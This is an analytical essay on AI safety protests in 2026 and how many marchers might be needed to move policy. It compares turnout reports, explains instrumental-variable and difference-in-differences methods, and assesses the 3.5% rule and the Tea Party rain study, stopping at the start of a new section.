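# How large AI safety protests need to be to change policy

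## AI safety protests so far, and how the effect of a protest is measured

AI safety protests are public demonstrations for limits on the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many protesters fear that companies will build systems nobody can control. The usual demand is an AI pause, a halt to the development of more capable AI systems by law, treaty or agreement between the companies. The movement is young. Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that two people came to the first protest of PauseAI UK, the British branch of an international campaign group, in 2023. The largest march so far, in London in November 2026, drew perhaps 1,000 people.

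Crowd counts are less reliable than they look, and any estimate of how much larger such marches would have to be to change what legislators do depends on them. The estimate also requires separating a march's effect on voters and politicians from the effect of other news in the same weeks.

### What the protesters demand, and of whom

The first big marches of 2026 addressed company leaders. In London on 28 February, marchers wanted the chief executives of the leading AI companies to say publicly that they support a pause. PauseAI (2026) called this the first step towards binding international regulation, and noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already backed a pause in principle. Three weeks later in San Francisco, Stop the AI Race made a narrower demand, that each company pause development if all the other leading companies did too (Dada, 2026, *AI safety groups protest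 in San Francisco, demand development pause*). This condition answers the objection that a company which stops alone would lose its place to a rival.

By the autumn, protesters were directing more of their demands at governments. On 20 October, the American nonprofit Irreplaceable, launched in August by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions, held a national walkout for a freeze on AI development. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) described the aim as a pause long enough for the public and Congress to set rules. Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported that November's London march ended at the gates of Downing Street, where speakers asked the British government for tighter regulation. Protests at company offices continued. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama,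 2026) described one at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, and a few activists have gone on hunger strike or blocked entrances.

PauseAI's goal is an international agreement, which no national legislature can deliver by itself. A legislature can at most push its own government to negotiate one. In *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, describes an international AI Safety Agency that would regulate a global pause and decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems. Any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system. Miller thinks states could enforce such an agreement because so few firms make the necessary chips.

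The right measure of a protest's effect depends on whom the protest is trying to influence. If a march targets an AI company and its chief executive endorses a pause the following week, the march may have achieved its goal even though no legislator has acted.

A wider anti-AI movement has different complaints from the safety campaigners. Its main British group is Pull the Plug, which a former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion set up at the end of 2025. The group wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report from the February march. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, its call for a march on 5 December, the group asks for democratic oversight and regulation, citing misinformation, surveillance, copyright and data centres but not extinction risk.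 The two camps sometimes march together, which makes it harder to say how many people have turned out specifically for AI safety.

### The record of turnout

Estimates of attendance at the London march on 28 February range from 300 people to thousands. PauseAI, which organised the march with Pull the Plug and some smaller groups, put it at more than 300. Transformer estimated 300 at the peak and reported Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered marching with "thousands", which is hard to believe because Pull the Plug had an incentive to count generously and still reported only 500.

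The gap between 300 and 500 is easier to explain. Miller wrote that the organisers' figures tend to reflect the largest number of people present at one time, whereas people come and go all afternoon. The February crowd was also too big for anyone there to see all of it at once, and Miller called the 300 "highly uncertain". According to Miller, the two organisations' supporters came in equal numbers, with some overlap, so the AI safety contingent at what was then the largest AI protest on record was probably somewhat over 150 people.

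The crowd figures for San Francisco are even less precise. Dada reported nearly 200 people at the Stop the AI Race march of 21 March, while Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, written for a local television station, reported "dozens". The group's second march, on 11 July, went from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, a picture report for the local news site Mission Local, put the crowd at "hundreds".

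Unlike the marches, the October walkout consisted of many small crowds on one day. KQED counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office and reported rallies across 50 American cities and campuses. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at one New York college. If each of the 50 sites drew two or three dozen people, the total would be 1,200 to 1,800, more than at any single march. That estimate rests on reports from only two sites, and many of the protesters carried placards about data centres and water.

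The highest figure for any single AI safety march is 1,000, for the march on 21 November. It comes from *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), a short item on a small news site that mentioned the march in passing two weeks later. Anadolu Agency, reporting from London that weekend, wrote of "hundreds". The two figures are compatible if the true number was in the high hundreds. PauseAI reportedly described the rally as its largest, so it presumably drew more than 300 people. It seems safest to treat 1,000 as an upper limit.

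| Date in 2026 | Place | Organiser | Demand | Kind of protest | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | Company leaders publicly back a pause | Joint: AI safety and wider anti-AI | PauseAI: more than 300. Transformer: 300 at the peak, 500 over the day by Pull the Plug's count. Extinction Rebellion UK: "thousands" |
| 21 March | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Each company pauses if all leading ones do | AI safety | Dada: nearly 200. Campbell: "dozens" |
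| 11 July | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Companies end their race to build the most powerful systems | AI safety | Hunter: hundreds |
| 20 October | 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | A freeze, and rules from Congress | Joint: AI safety and wider anti-AI | KQED: about two dozen at one site. News 12: dozens at another |
| 21 November | London | PauseAI | A pause, and tighter rules from the government | AI safety | Mills: around 1,000. Anadolu Agency: hundreds |
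| 5 December | London | Extinction Rebellion, Pull the Plug | State controls on AI and data centres | Wider anti-AI | Mills: hundreds |

Researchers who compare protests in different places often use the participation share, which is turnout divided by the population of the country, county or district. The share depends heavily on which population is used. A thousand marchers in London are about 0.0014% of the United Kingdom's 69 million people but about 0.011% of London's nine million, a share about eight times as large. A threshold calculated using one population therefore does not apply to shares calculated using the other.

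When Miller began to spend most of his time on PauseAI UK in 2025, the group's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people.

### What counts as moving policy

"Changing policy" can mean anything from drawing a sympathetic remark to putting a company under a court order. It helps to divide this range into five levels.

1. A statement. A legislator gives a speech, asks a question or signs a letter. In September 2026 more than 70 British parliamentarians pressed the Labour politician Andy Burnham to support international safeguards on superintelligent AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026).
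2. A bill, or an amendment to one. That same month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. In Britain the MP Iqbal Mohamed tabled an amendment to a cyber security bill that PauseAI UK had proposed.
3. A recorded vote, or roll-call vote, in which the legislature publishes how each member voted. This is the first rung at which every legislator present has to take a side, and for that reason researchers like it.
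4. A law. The European Union's AI Act reached this rung in 2024.
5. Enforcement. Some authority checks what companies do and penalises those that break the rules. It can lag well behind the law: when the AI Act entered into force, key provisions were not due to apply for another two years.

A treaty adds steps between the third and fifth rungs, because governments have to negotiate it and then ratify it at home.

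Some responses to a protest are riskier for a politician than others. Signing a letter takes a minute and commits the signatory to very little. Voting for a pause could anger employers, party leaders and donors, and the vote stays on the record. Researchers studying the same marches will therefore find many successes if they count statements and hardly any if they count only laws. Anyone who claims that a protest needs a certain number of people should say which outcome they mean.

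PauseAI UK has reached the second rung. In August 2025 it published an open letter to Demis Hassabis that 63 politicians eventually signed. In December it helped to organise a debate in Westminster Hall, the second debating chamber of the House of Commons, where MPs discuss subjects without passing anything. It sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches, and Miller believes that three members used its notes. The amendment came out of the group's working relationship with one of those three. This was ordinary lobbying by a group with about 20 volunteers who help behind the scenes for more than three hours a month. The march of February 2026, the group's largest up to then, came two months after the debate. Earlier, smaller protests may have helped the group gain access to politicians, but it could have taken all of these steps without a crowd.

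### Why comparing large and small protests misleads

The causal effect of a protest is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, or with a smaller one. Write Y(n) for the outcome when n people march, say the number of legislators who back a bill. The effect of a march of 1,000 is then

Y(1,000) − Y(0),

while the effect of adding 700 people to a march of 300 is

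Y(1,000) − Y(300).

The effect of holding a protest can be very different from the effect of adding people to it. Perhaps the first 300 marchers attract television coverage and the next 700 add nothing, or perhaps nobody notices a march until it fills a square. A study of whether protest works at all estimates the effect of holding one, but an organiser deciding whether to spend money on a bigger crowd needs to know the effect of the extra people.

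However, we can observe only one value of Y for any one place and day. For example, the open letter to Hassabis criticised Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments, after the company had not given the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later, the institute did get early access to the next big model, Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have caused this change, or Google may have planned to grant access anyway. We can't observe what would have happened in autumn 2025 without the letter.

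Researchers can't observe what would have happened without a protest, so they need something to compare it with. The obvious comparison, a place or month with a smaller protest, is misleading because public concern raises both turnout and the chance of policy change. Often this concern is a rise in salience, or how important people consider an issue compared with others. Someone can favour a pause for years without thinking about it when voting. When salience rises, the same person may join a march and may also write to their MP, who would then have heard about the issue even without the march.

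The events of September 2026 show how hard it is to separate a protest's effect from other causes. On the 8th Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, publicly accused that company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* reproduced both statements, along with one from the 9th in which Senator Chris Murphy accused the companies of a blind race. The press had reported the appeal from the 70 British parliamentarians by the 12th. PauseAI UK demonstrated at Downing Street on the 15th, after these politicians had spoken out, and Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to its campaign in the preceding days. A chart of monthly turnout and monthly statements by politicians would still show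 both rising that autumn, and a careless reader would credit the protesters with influencing the politicians when the warnings had prompted both groups to act.

PauseAI UK expects AI progress to be "the primary driver" of its growth.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. Suppose most voters worry about AI in ten districts and few do in another ten. Marches in the worried districts draw 1,000 people each, and six of the ten legislators back a bill. Marches in the other districts draw 100 people each, and two of the ten legislators back it. The larger marches appear to have won four extra votes, but the figures would be the same if the legislators had followed the polls and the marches had changed no one's mind.

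Organising effort can also produce this pattern. Miller observed that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests is always strongly correlated with the work that goes into organising them. An energetic group probably also writes more memos to MPs, so large protests will tend to coincide with more lobbying. Politicians can influence protests too. Irreplaceable put statements by Sanders and Murphy on the page where it recruited people for the walkout, so the politicians' words were helping to bring in protesters. In other cases, a simple comparison can underestimate the effect of protests. People sometimes march in greatest numbers when a legislature is about to do the opposite of what they want, which makes large protests look useless or even harmful.

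Researchers can adjust for concern if a survey has measured it. But surveys rarely provide data on single districts, and they measure opinion better than salience. Two other methods are designed to work without measuring concern.

### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable is something that changes turnout by chance and affects the outcome in no other way. The standard example is rain, which keeps some people at home and falls whether or not a town's residents are worried. If legislators from towns where it rained then behave differently from legislators from towns where it stayed dry, the difference in turnout is a likely reason.

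Suppose 200 towns plan a march for the same Saturday, each town has one legislator, and it rains in half of the towns. (All the numbers are invented.) In the dry towns the average turnout is 500, and 34 of the 100 legislators later vote for an AI bill. In the wet towns the average turnout is 300, and 30 of the 100 vote for it. The estimate is the gap in votes divided by the gap in turnout:

(34% − 30%) ÷ (500 − 300) = 4 percentage points ÷ 200 marchers.

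That is two points for every 100 extra marchers. Concern about AI doesn't affect this estimate, because on average it was the same in both sets of towns.

This method depends on assumptions that can each fail. Towns where it rains a lot may differ politically from towns where it doesn't, so a careful study compares each town's weather with what is normal there at that time of year. It is harder to deal with the possibility that rain affects the outcome in ways other than by reducing turnout. If rain keeps photographers away as well as marchers, the estimate combines the effect of turnout with the effect of press coverage. Rain may also make those who do come look more determined, so that a wet march of 300 has more influence per person than a dry one. Statistics alone can't settle whether rain has such side effects, so readers have to judge whether it is plausible that rain matters only through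 turnout.

Even if rainfall is a perfect instrument for protest size, the estimate covers only the effect of the least committed protesters, who go home when it rains, and not the effect of the core who would have marched in a storm.

The four-point gap in the example could also be due to chance. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by luck alone, is about 6.6 points, so the result is indistinguishable from zero. Detecting an effect of that size at the usual standard of evidence would take roughly 2,200 towns. In practice it would take more, because one weather front brings rain to many neighbouring towns at once, so they aren't independent trials. Studies of this kind therefore require movements that march in a great many places on the same day.

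### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences compares changes over time between places with more protest and places with less. Its big advantage is that the two groups can differ from the start, as they nearly always do.

In another example with invented numbers, 100 districts hold an AI march in October and 100 don't, and a researcher counts the legislators in each group who publicly support a pause.

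| | August | December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts with a march | 20 | 35 | +15 |
| Districts without a march | 10 | 18 | +8 |

Comparing the two groups in December gives the marches credit for 17 legislators, but 10 of those were there in August. Comparing the march districts with their own past gives 15, but support was growing everywhere. The method subtracts one change from the other:

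(35 − 20) − (18 − 10) = 7.

The estimated effect is seven legislators, assuming that support in the march districts would also have grown by eight without any marches. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption. They can't verify it directly because it concerns something that didn't happen, but they can check whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier months. If the groups were already diverging in the spring, an October march can't fully explain the difference between them.

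The assumption looks weak for AI. Most of the sites on Irreplaceable's list for the October walkout were universities, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Brown and Michigan. September's warnings from inside the AI companies very likely had more effect in university towns than elsewhere. Support there might have grown by 15 even without a walkout, and the method would count that growth as an effect of the walkout.

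The comparison can also miss a real effect. A march that leads the national news reaches legislators in every district, including those in the comparison group. Subtracting one group's result from the other's removes any effect the march had equally on both, leaving only the extra local effect. This is a problem for a movement whose biggest marches have taken place in one capital city and addressed one national government, because there is no version of Britain without PauseAI's marches to compare against. Comparing countries is the nearest substitute. Miller cites London's having had the largest AI protests of any city since 2023 as evidence that the group increased turnout, but concedes that "there are a million confounders", meaning other differences that could explain the same result.

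In principle, the October walkout suits both methods much better than any London march does. It was held at dozens of sites on a single day with one demand, and members of Congress vote on the record. But too few people took part. At a site that would draw two dozen people, rain might keep perhaps ten away, and no analysis of roll-call votes could detect the effect of ten missing protesters. Estimates of the effect of each extra protester therefore have to come from much larger movements on other issues.

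## The view that 3.5% of the population is enough

The best-known estimate of how large a protest movement has to be is the 3.5% rule, which comes from research on revolutions. According to the rule, a government gives way once 3.5% of its population has joined a single mass protest against it. That would take about 12 million people in the United States and 2.4 million in Britain. If the rule held for AI policy and no smaller protest could succeed, London's largest AI safety march so far, which drew at most 1,000 people, would have to grow about 2,400-fold.

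Many activists treat 3.5% as a target. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) described how the figure spread through podcasts, newsletters and Reddit threads, and quoted an organiser who called it "kind of a golden rule". Erica Chenoweth, the political scientist who found the pattern, is more cautious than most people who repeat it.

### Where the figure comes from

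In *The Rebel's Dilemma* (1995), the political scientist Mark Lichbach proposed that 5% of a population could topple a government, and that no opposition movement could mobilise more. This limit follows from the free-rider problem. If a dictator falls, everyone who wanted him gone benefits, including those who stayed at home, so most people let others take the risk.

Chenoweth and Maria Stephan later made a test possible by collecting data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede from a state. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they reported that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

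Matthews (2020), in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, recounts that Chenoweth found the 3.5% figure after the book came out, while preparing a workshop for activists. Every campaign in the data that had mobilised at least 3.5% of the population had won. Chenoweth made the finding public in a 2013 talk, *The success of nonviolent civil resistance*, and began the talk by asking the audience to imagine living in a very repressive country with fake elections.

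The rule uses narrow definitions of participation and success. According to Commons Library, a collection of resources for activists, participation means the number of people observed at a campaign's largest single event, usually a demonstration, not the total over the whole campaign. A campaign succeeded only if it achieved all its stated goals within a year of that peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Matthews gives the window as two years from the end of the campaign. A campaign that won only significant concessions counted as a "limited success", so a movement for an AI pause that won a law on safety testing would not count as a success.

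Most of the nonviolent mass movements that succeeded never mobilised 3.5% of the population, as Chenoweth (2020) pointed out in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*. At best, then, reaching 3.5% is enough to win, but a movement well below that can still win. People often get this wrong. Harvard Kennedy School, where Chenoweth works, has described the rule as the observation that most successful movements mobilised at least 3.5%.

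### The case for a threshold

There are good reasons to think that a crowd of this size could bring down a government. It can stop a capital city from working, so that the people in charge lose money and control. It is also evidence of much wider support, because for each person willing to face the police, there are usually many who sympathise but stay indoors. And it may persuade people the government relies on to stop supporting it. *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion* (Cebul, 2025), a report from Chenoweth's university, lists business interests, religious organisations, civic groups and the security forces as the main "pillars of support" that a campaign tries to pull away.

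Defections could produce a real threshold, because each one encourages more. An officer's best choice is to do whatever he expects the rest of the army to do, so a regime can look solid until it suddenly collapses. In the Philippines in 1986, millions of people filled the streets of Manila and the Marcos government fell on the fourth day. *The '3.5% rule'* (Robson, 2019), an article that did much to popularise the figure, cites this case alongside Georgia in 2003, where protesters carrying flowers stormed the parliament and ousted President Eduard Shevardnadze.

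The statistics also support the idea that larger campaigns are more likely to succeed. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, re-ran the main regressions from the 2011 book. One of the fullest covers 134 violent and nonviolent campaigns. It estimates how the chance of success varies with turnout, holding constant factors including the country's population, how democratic it was and whether the state used violence against the campaign. The coefficient on the logarithm of peak participants is 0.39, and the one on the logarithm of population is −0.46. Because these are nearly equal and opposite, turnout and population affect the predicted chance of success almost entirely through their ratio, which is the share of the population that took part. Doubling turnout multiplies the odds of success by about 1.3, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 57%.

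This result is good evidence that larger campaigns won more often, but it isn't evidence for a threshold, because the model fits a smooth curve and wouldn't show a jump at 3.5% even if there were one.

### Few campaigns lie above the line

Very few movements have ever brought out 3.5% of a country at once, so an unbroken record of wins among them is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose, for illustration, that ten campaigns had reached 3.5% and all ten had won. Even if such campaigns really failed 26% of the time, all ten would win by chance about once in twenty tries. With twenty campaigns, the same would be true of a 14% failure rate. But luck alone is a poor explanation. If reaching 3.5% made no difference and each of the ten had only the 53% chance of an average nonviolent campaign, all of them would win about once in 570 tries.

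These calculations treat the campaigns as independent, but they weren't. The successful campaigns that Chenoweth counts above 3.5% include the Velvet Revolution in Czechoslovakia, the Singing Revolution in the Baltic states and the fall of communism in Albania. All three happened within a few years, as Soviet power in Europe was collapsing.

An exception has since turned up in Bahrain, where a movement that began in 2011 drew more than 6% of the population at its peak and, in Chenoweth's judgement, decisively failed. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that Chenoweth has found one other exception, Brunei in 1962. Chenoweth's explanation is that both were small monarchies with a powerful protector, Saudi Arabia for Bahrain and Britain for Brunei. That is plausible, but it also weakens the rule. If foreign backing can save a government from 6% of its people, the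 loss of foreign backing may explain a good part of what happened in 1989, which was credited to the crowds.

Hong Kong may be another exception. An opinion piece in The New European noted that two million of the territory's roughly seven million people had joined the pro-democracy protests. Such crowd estimates deserve suspicion, but a crowd one eighth as large would still have passed 3.5%, and the movement didn't win democracy.

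Crowds also grow when victory is near. While the police are shooting, only the most committed people come out. Once soldiers start refusing orders, joining is much safer, and many people want to have taken part. The size of a revolution's largest protest can therefore be partly a result of the government's collapse, so a campaign that drew the same number of people in a stable country couldn't expect the same outcome.

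Chenoweth also says that momentum, organisation and leadership probably matter about as much as numbers, and that a movement often needs them before it can reach 3.5%. The campaigns in the data took place before anyone had heard of the rule, and Chenoweth warns that nobody knows whether it will hold for people who set out to reach the threshold. According to an article published by PBS (2023), social media has made it far easier to mobilise 3.5% of a population than it was 50 or 100 years ago. If so, a crowd of a given size is now weaker evidence of an organisation that can keep going after the protest ends.

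### Disputes over the data

Some critics think the dataset itself is wrong. Anisin (2020), in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance*, added campaigns from the nineteenth century and others that Chenoweth and Stephan had left out, and sorted them into four kinds instead of two. The success rate was 48% for nonviolent campaigns, 61% for those that used unarmed violence such as throwing stones, 60% for those that used it in reaction to state violence, and 30% for fully violent ones.

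Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin replied in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance* (2021), citing Madagascar's campaign of 1991 to 1993, which Anisin had classed as unarmed violence although only 2% of its 147 recorded events involved throwing rocks. They also suggested that Anisin may have mistaken an effect of size for an effect of violence, because a very large movement is more likely to win, to include somebody who throws a stone, and to have a reporter there when it happens. Anisin defended the category in *Reinforcing Criticisms of Civil Resistance* (2021), which sets out ways unarmed violence could help a campaign succeed.

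Onken and her colleagues also found a weakness in Chenoweth and Stephan's comparison. Movements with broad appeal may choose nonviolence because they can draw large crowds, while those with little support turn to weapons. The gap between the success rates of nonviolent and violent campaigns, 53% and 26%, would then partly reflect how popular the causes already were. The same doubt applies to the 3.5% rule, since a cause that can bring out that share of the population was probably popular before the protests began.

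Another problem is that failed nonviolent campaigns are easy to overlook. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq listed 13 South American campaigns missing from the dataset. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. Chenoweth agreed that the first version had gaps but thought Lehoucq might have used different inclusion criteria. Dworschak then simulated the effect of such gaps on the regression described above. Adding one failed nonviolent campaign usually made the advantage of nonviolence statistically indistinguishable from zero.

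Missing failures are a much bigger problem for the book's headline claim than for the 3.5% rule. Historians can easily miss a failed campaign of a few thousand people, but probably not one that put 3.5% of a country on the streets. If the missing failures were mostly small, adding them would make size look more important.

A more serious problem with relying on the historical record is that nonviolent campaigns now succeed less often. Their success rate rose from 40% in the 1940s to 70% in the early 2000s, according to Matthews, and has since fallen. Chenoweth's explanation, as Cebul summarises it, is that recent movements have been smaller, more often had a violent fringe, and depended too heavily on street protest and digital organising. Governments have also become better at suppressing them. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, adds that the United States and other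 countries are now less willing or able to hold violent governments to account. Repression abroad has little to do with AI marches in London or San Francisco, but relying on street protest and online recruitment could weaken the AI safety movement too.

### From toppling a government to passing a law

We might learn little about legislation from even a perfect dataset of revolutions. Matthews found no campaign for social change in a liberal Western democracy among the cases. The dataset has no nonviolent campaign of any kind from Britain, the United States, France, Italy, Australia or New Zealand. The practical reason, according to PBS, is that it is easy to say whether a dictator fell and much harder to say whether a campaign for civil rights or animal welfare succeeded. In a 2016 radio interview, Chenoweth asked whether anti-nuclear campaigns and movements for social reform have similar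 success rates, and answered "we don't know yet".

Matthews wrote about Extinction Rebellion as a supporter and member. Its American website had said that if 3.5% of a population kept up its resistance, governments "inevitably concede or collapse under the pressure". Speaker notes for its public talks gave a lower requirement of between 1% and 3%. Roger Hallam, one of its founders, said that the process was happening in a Western democracy for the first time, effectively admitting that there was no evidence from such countries. Matthews argues that this misuse of the research did practical harm by committing the group to mass disruption in capital cities and leading it to dismiss lobbying, reports and work with established charities. This is relevant to AI campaigners because Pull the Plug has roots in Extinction Rebellion.

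Some members also had doubts. Rupert Read, a spokesperson, told a meeting in Sheffield in December 2019 that the rule had never been borne out in a Western industrial democracy. He added that the campaigns that reached 3.5% had never aimed for that figure and got there by trying to speak to most of their country.

A government can refuse protesters' demands on AI and stay in power at least until the next election, which removes most of the threat that made the crowds in Manila so effective. It also stays in power if it gives way, so it has much less reason to resist than a dictator facing prison or exile. A defender of the rule could therefore argue that laws ought to be easier to win than revolutions. But the other reasons to expect a threshold are weaker too. A legal march on a Saturday afternoon disrupts very little, and Members of Parliament can learn what the public thinks about AI from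 a poll. No soldiers have to choose a side, and the nearest equivalent to a defection is a member of the governing party voting against its leaders.

Democratic governments can also make partial concessions. Matthews describes how they adopt a few of a movement's demands, offer its leaders positions, or channel it into official procedures. A government could try any of these to end AI protests without agreeing to pause AI development.

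The closest thing to a direct test took place in New Zealand, where an estimated 170,000 people, 3.5% of the population, joined a climate strike on 27 September 2019. Greenpeace's local branch said this was "enough to change our world". The government had already introduced a bill in May to cut net carbon emissions to zero by 2050. Parliament passed it in November, so the strike can at most have helped it through.

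Cebul gives examples of legislatures that gave in to mass protests. In 2016, protests in South Korea pushed a reluctant parliament to impeach President Park Geun-hye. This is probably the best evidence that huge protests can move legislators in a democracy, although removing a leader is a yes-or-no decision, like those the 3.5% rule was based on. In Georgia, protesters forced the government in 2023 to withdraw a bill on "foreign agents", aimed at non-governmental organisations, but the government passed it the following year despite new protests. Blocking a bill is also easier than getting one passed, and an AI pause would have to be passed and then kept in force for years.

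### The No Kings protests

The American No Kings movement, which accuses President Donald Trump of seizing powers that belong to Congress and the courts, is the largest recent attempt to approach the threshold in a democracy. Its first national day of protest, on 14 June 2025, drew an estimated four to six million people, or 1.2% to 1.8% of the population. The second, on 18 October, drew nearly seven million, about 2%. For the third, on 28 March 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives an estimate of eight million people at 3,300 rallies. That is about 2.3% of the population, or two thirds of the 3.5% threshold.

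Organisers supply some of the counts behind such totals. In Boston, for example, they estimated the crowd in March at 180,000 after studying aerial footage (GBH News, 2026). Even so, national turnout was very large unless the total is badly wrong.

Congress barely responded to the first two rounds of protests. It could have restricted the president's powers over tariffs and deportations, investigated corruption or begun an impeachment. Cebul wrote in November 2025 that the Republican majority had declined to defend Congress's powers. He thought serious oversight was unlikely unless the Democrats regained control, which could happen in January 2027 at the earliest. Many Republicans hold seats that no Democrat can realistically win, so even a large protest by people who would never have voted for them poses little threat. Businesses mostly kept quiet for fear of retaliation, and even big protests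 got little press attention.

The administration didn't soften either. Federal agents killed civilians in Minneapolis in early 2026, which set off new protests, according to the Brennan Center's *International Lessons on Democratic Backsliding and Recovery* (2026). The day before the March rallies, a White House spokeswoman called them "Trump Derangement Therapy Sessions".

None of this refutes the 3.5% rule, because No Kings hasn't reached 3.5%. If March 2026 was the movement's peak, the one-year window for success is also still open. We also can't observe what Congress or the president would have done without the protests. But most successful movements in Chenoweth's data won with less than 3.5%, so falling slightly short of that share doesn't adequately explain why No Kings has achieved so little in Congress. Cebul expects any success to come through elections, and for that the movement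 needs a working alliance with the Democratic Party, which many of the movement's activists distrust. Democratic candidates did far better in the 2025 special elections than the party had in 2024. The protests may have contributed to that, or anger at Trump may have caused both the protests and the better results.

Protests by 2% of the US population, about seven million people, might achieve more for AI safety than protests of that size have for No Kings, because an AI pause wouldn't require Republicans to turn on their own president in quite the same way.

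## The view that every extra protester adds influence

A movement may not need to reach any particular size before legislators respond. If each additional person at a rally wins a few votes or helps to start a local group, a crowd of 2,000 achieves more than a crowd of 1,000, even though both are far below 3.5% of the population. The best evidence for this view comes from the Tea Party, an American movement for lower taxes and smaller government. Its first national day of protest drew less than 0.3% of the population, yet seems to have changed how members of Congress voted.

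Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, reached that conclusion by comparing places where it rained during the rallies with places where it stayed dry. Other researchers have since used the weather to study the Women's March of 2017 and the first Earth Day in 1970.

### The Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009

The Tea Party grew out of anger at government spending after the 2008 financial crisis. In February 2009 Rick Santelli, an editor at the business channel CNBC, attacked a plan to refinance mortgages and called on air for a "Chicago Tea Party". A few small protests followed. On 15 April, the day American tax returns are due, between 440,000 and 810,000 people rallied in 542 counties. The lower figure is the average of three sets of crowd estimates, and the upper one is the sum of the highest estimates for each county.

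These rallies suited a study of rain because they all took place on the same day, which the tax calendar had fixed in advance, so organisers couldn't reschedule to avoid rain. Madestam and colleagues counted a county as rainy if it got at least a tenth of an inch, as 588 of the 2,758 counties in their data did. They compared these with dry counties that had a similar historical chance of rain in April, and adjusted for region, population, income, unemployment, race and past election results. Rain on the day didn't predict how counties had voted in 2008, as expected if it fell by chance.

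The estimate then takes three steps.

1. Rain and turnout. On average, 0.16% of residents attended a rally. Rain lowered that share by 0.082 percentage points, which roughly halved the crowds.
2. Rain and votes. In the November 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, Republican votes amounted to about 15% of a county's whole population, counting children and everyone else who didn't vote. In rainy counties the figure was 1.04 points lower.
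3. Votes per protester. Dividing the effect on votes by the effect on turnout gives 12.59. One percentage point more of the population protesting raised the share voting Republican by about 12 points, which means about 12 extra votes for each extra protester.

Rain had no detectable effect on the number of Democratic votes. The rallies therefore seem to have brought more conservatives to the polls, and there is little sign that they converted Democrats.

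The estimate of twelve votes per protester is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 21. It also depends on the crowd counts. If the highest estimate for each county is correct, rain kept away 0.17% of residents instead of 0.082%, and the same loss of votes is about six per protester. The paper's national total of 3.2 to 5.8 million extra Republican votes implies only about seven per protester. Nobody has observed what happens when an extra percentage point of a county's residents protest, because that would be about six times the average turnout.

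### One roll-call vote in 24

The voting records of sitting House members are more important for the question of what legislators do. The American Conservative Union, a lobbying group, scores each member from 0 to 100 every year on how often they took the conservative side in selected roll-call votes. Through 2008, members from districts where it would rain on the day of the rallies had voted much like the others. Madestam and colleagues found that the rain lowered these members' scores by 1.9 to 2.8 points in 2009 and by 3.2 to 4.3 points in 2010.

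The 2010 score covered 24 votes, so each was worth about 4.2 points. Members whose districts had rain on the day of the rally therefore cast roughly one fewer conservative vote out of 24. That shift is small next to the 85-point gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, and Madestam and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bills would have passed anyway.

They also found that Democratic members were about nine percentage points more likely to retire before the 2010 election if their district had stayed dry. But only about a dozen Democrats retired, so a few personal decisions could have produced that result.

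How many missing protesters correspond to one changed vote? We can recover the turnout lost to rain by dividing its effect on votes by the effect per protester:

1.04 ÷ 12.59 ≈ 0.083% of residents.

A congressional district had about 700,000 residents, so rain kept away about 580 people in a district where it rained. The average district had about 1,100 protesters. On these figures, 580 fewer protesters in a district were associated with about one fewer conservative vote in 24. With the highest crowd counts, the same change in votes corresponded to about 1,200 fewer protesters.

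This calculation is rough because the turnout figures are for counties, while the voting scores are for congressional districts. Madestam and colleagues had no count of protesters by district.

It also mostly describes the effect of more people joining a rally that is taking place anyway, on a day when hundreds of other towns are holding one, though rain did make a county less likely to have any reported rally. A group that brought 580 people to a district where no movement existed might have no influence.

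The figure of 580 is not a threshold either. Because the study only compares wet places with dry ones, it can give only one average effect per protester. It can't show whether the hundredth person at a rally matters more than the thousandth, or whether very small rallies have any effect. The evidence shows only that the extra protesters made a difference on average, which is a weaker claim than the view that every extra protester adds influence.

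### How a rally could matter a year later

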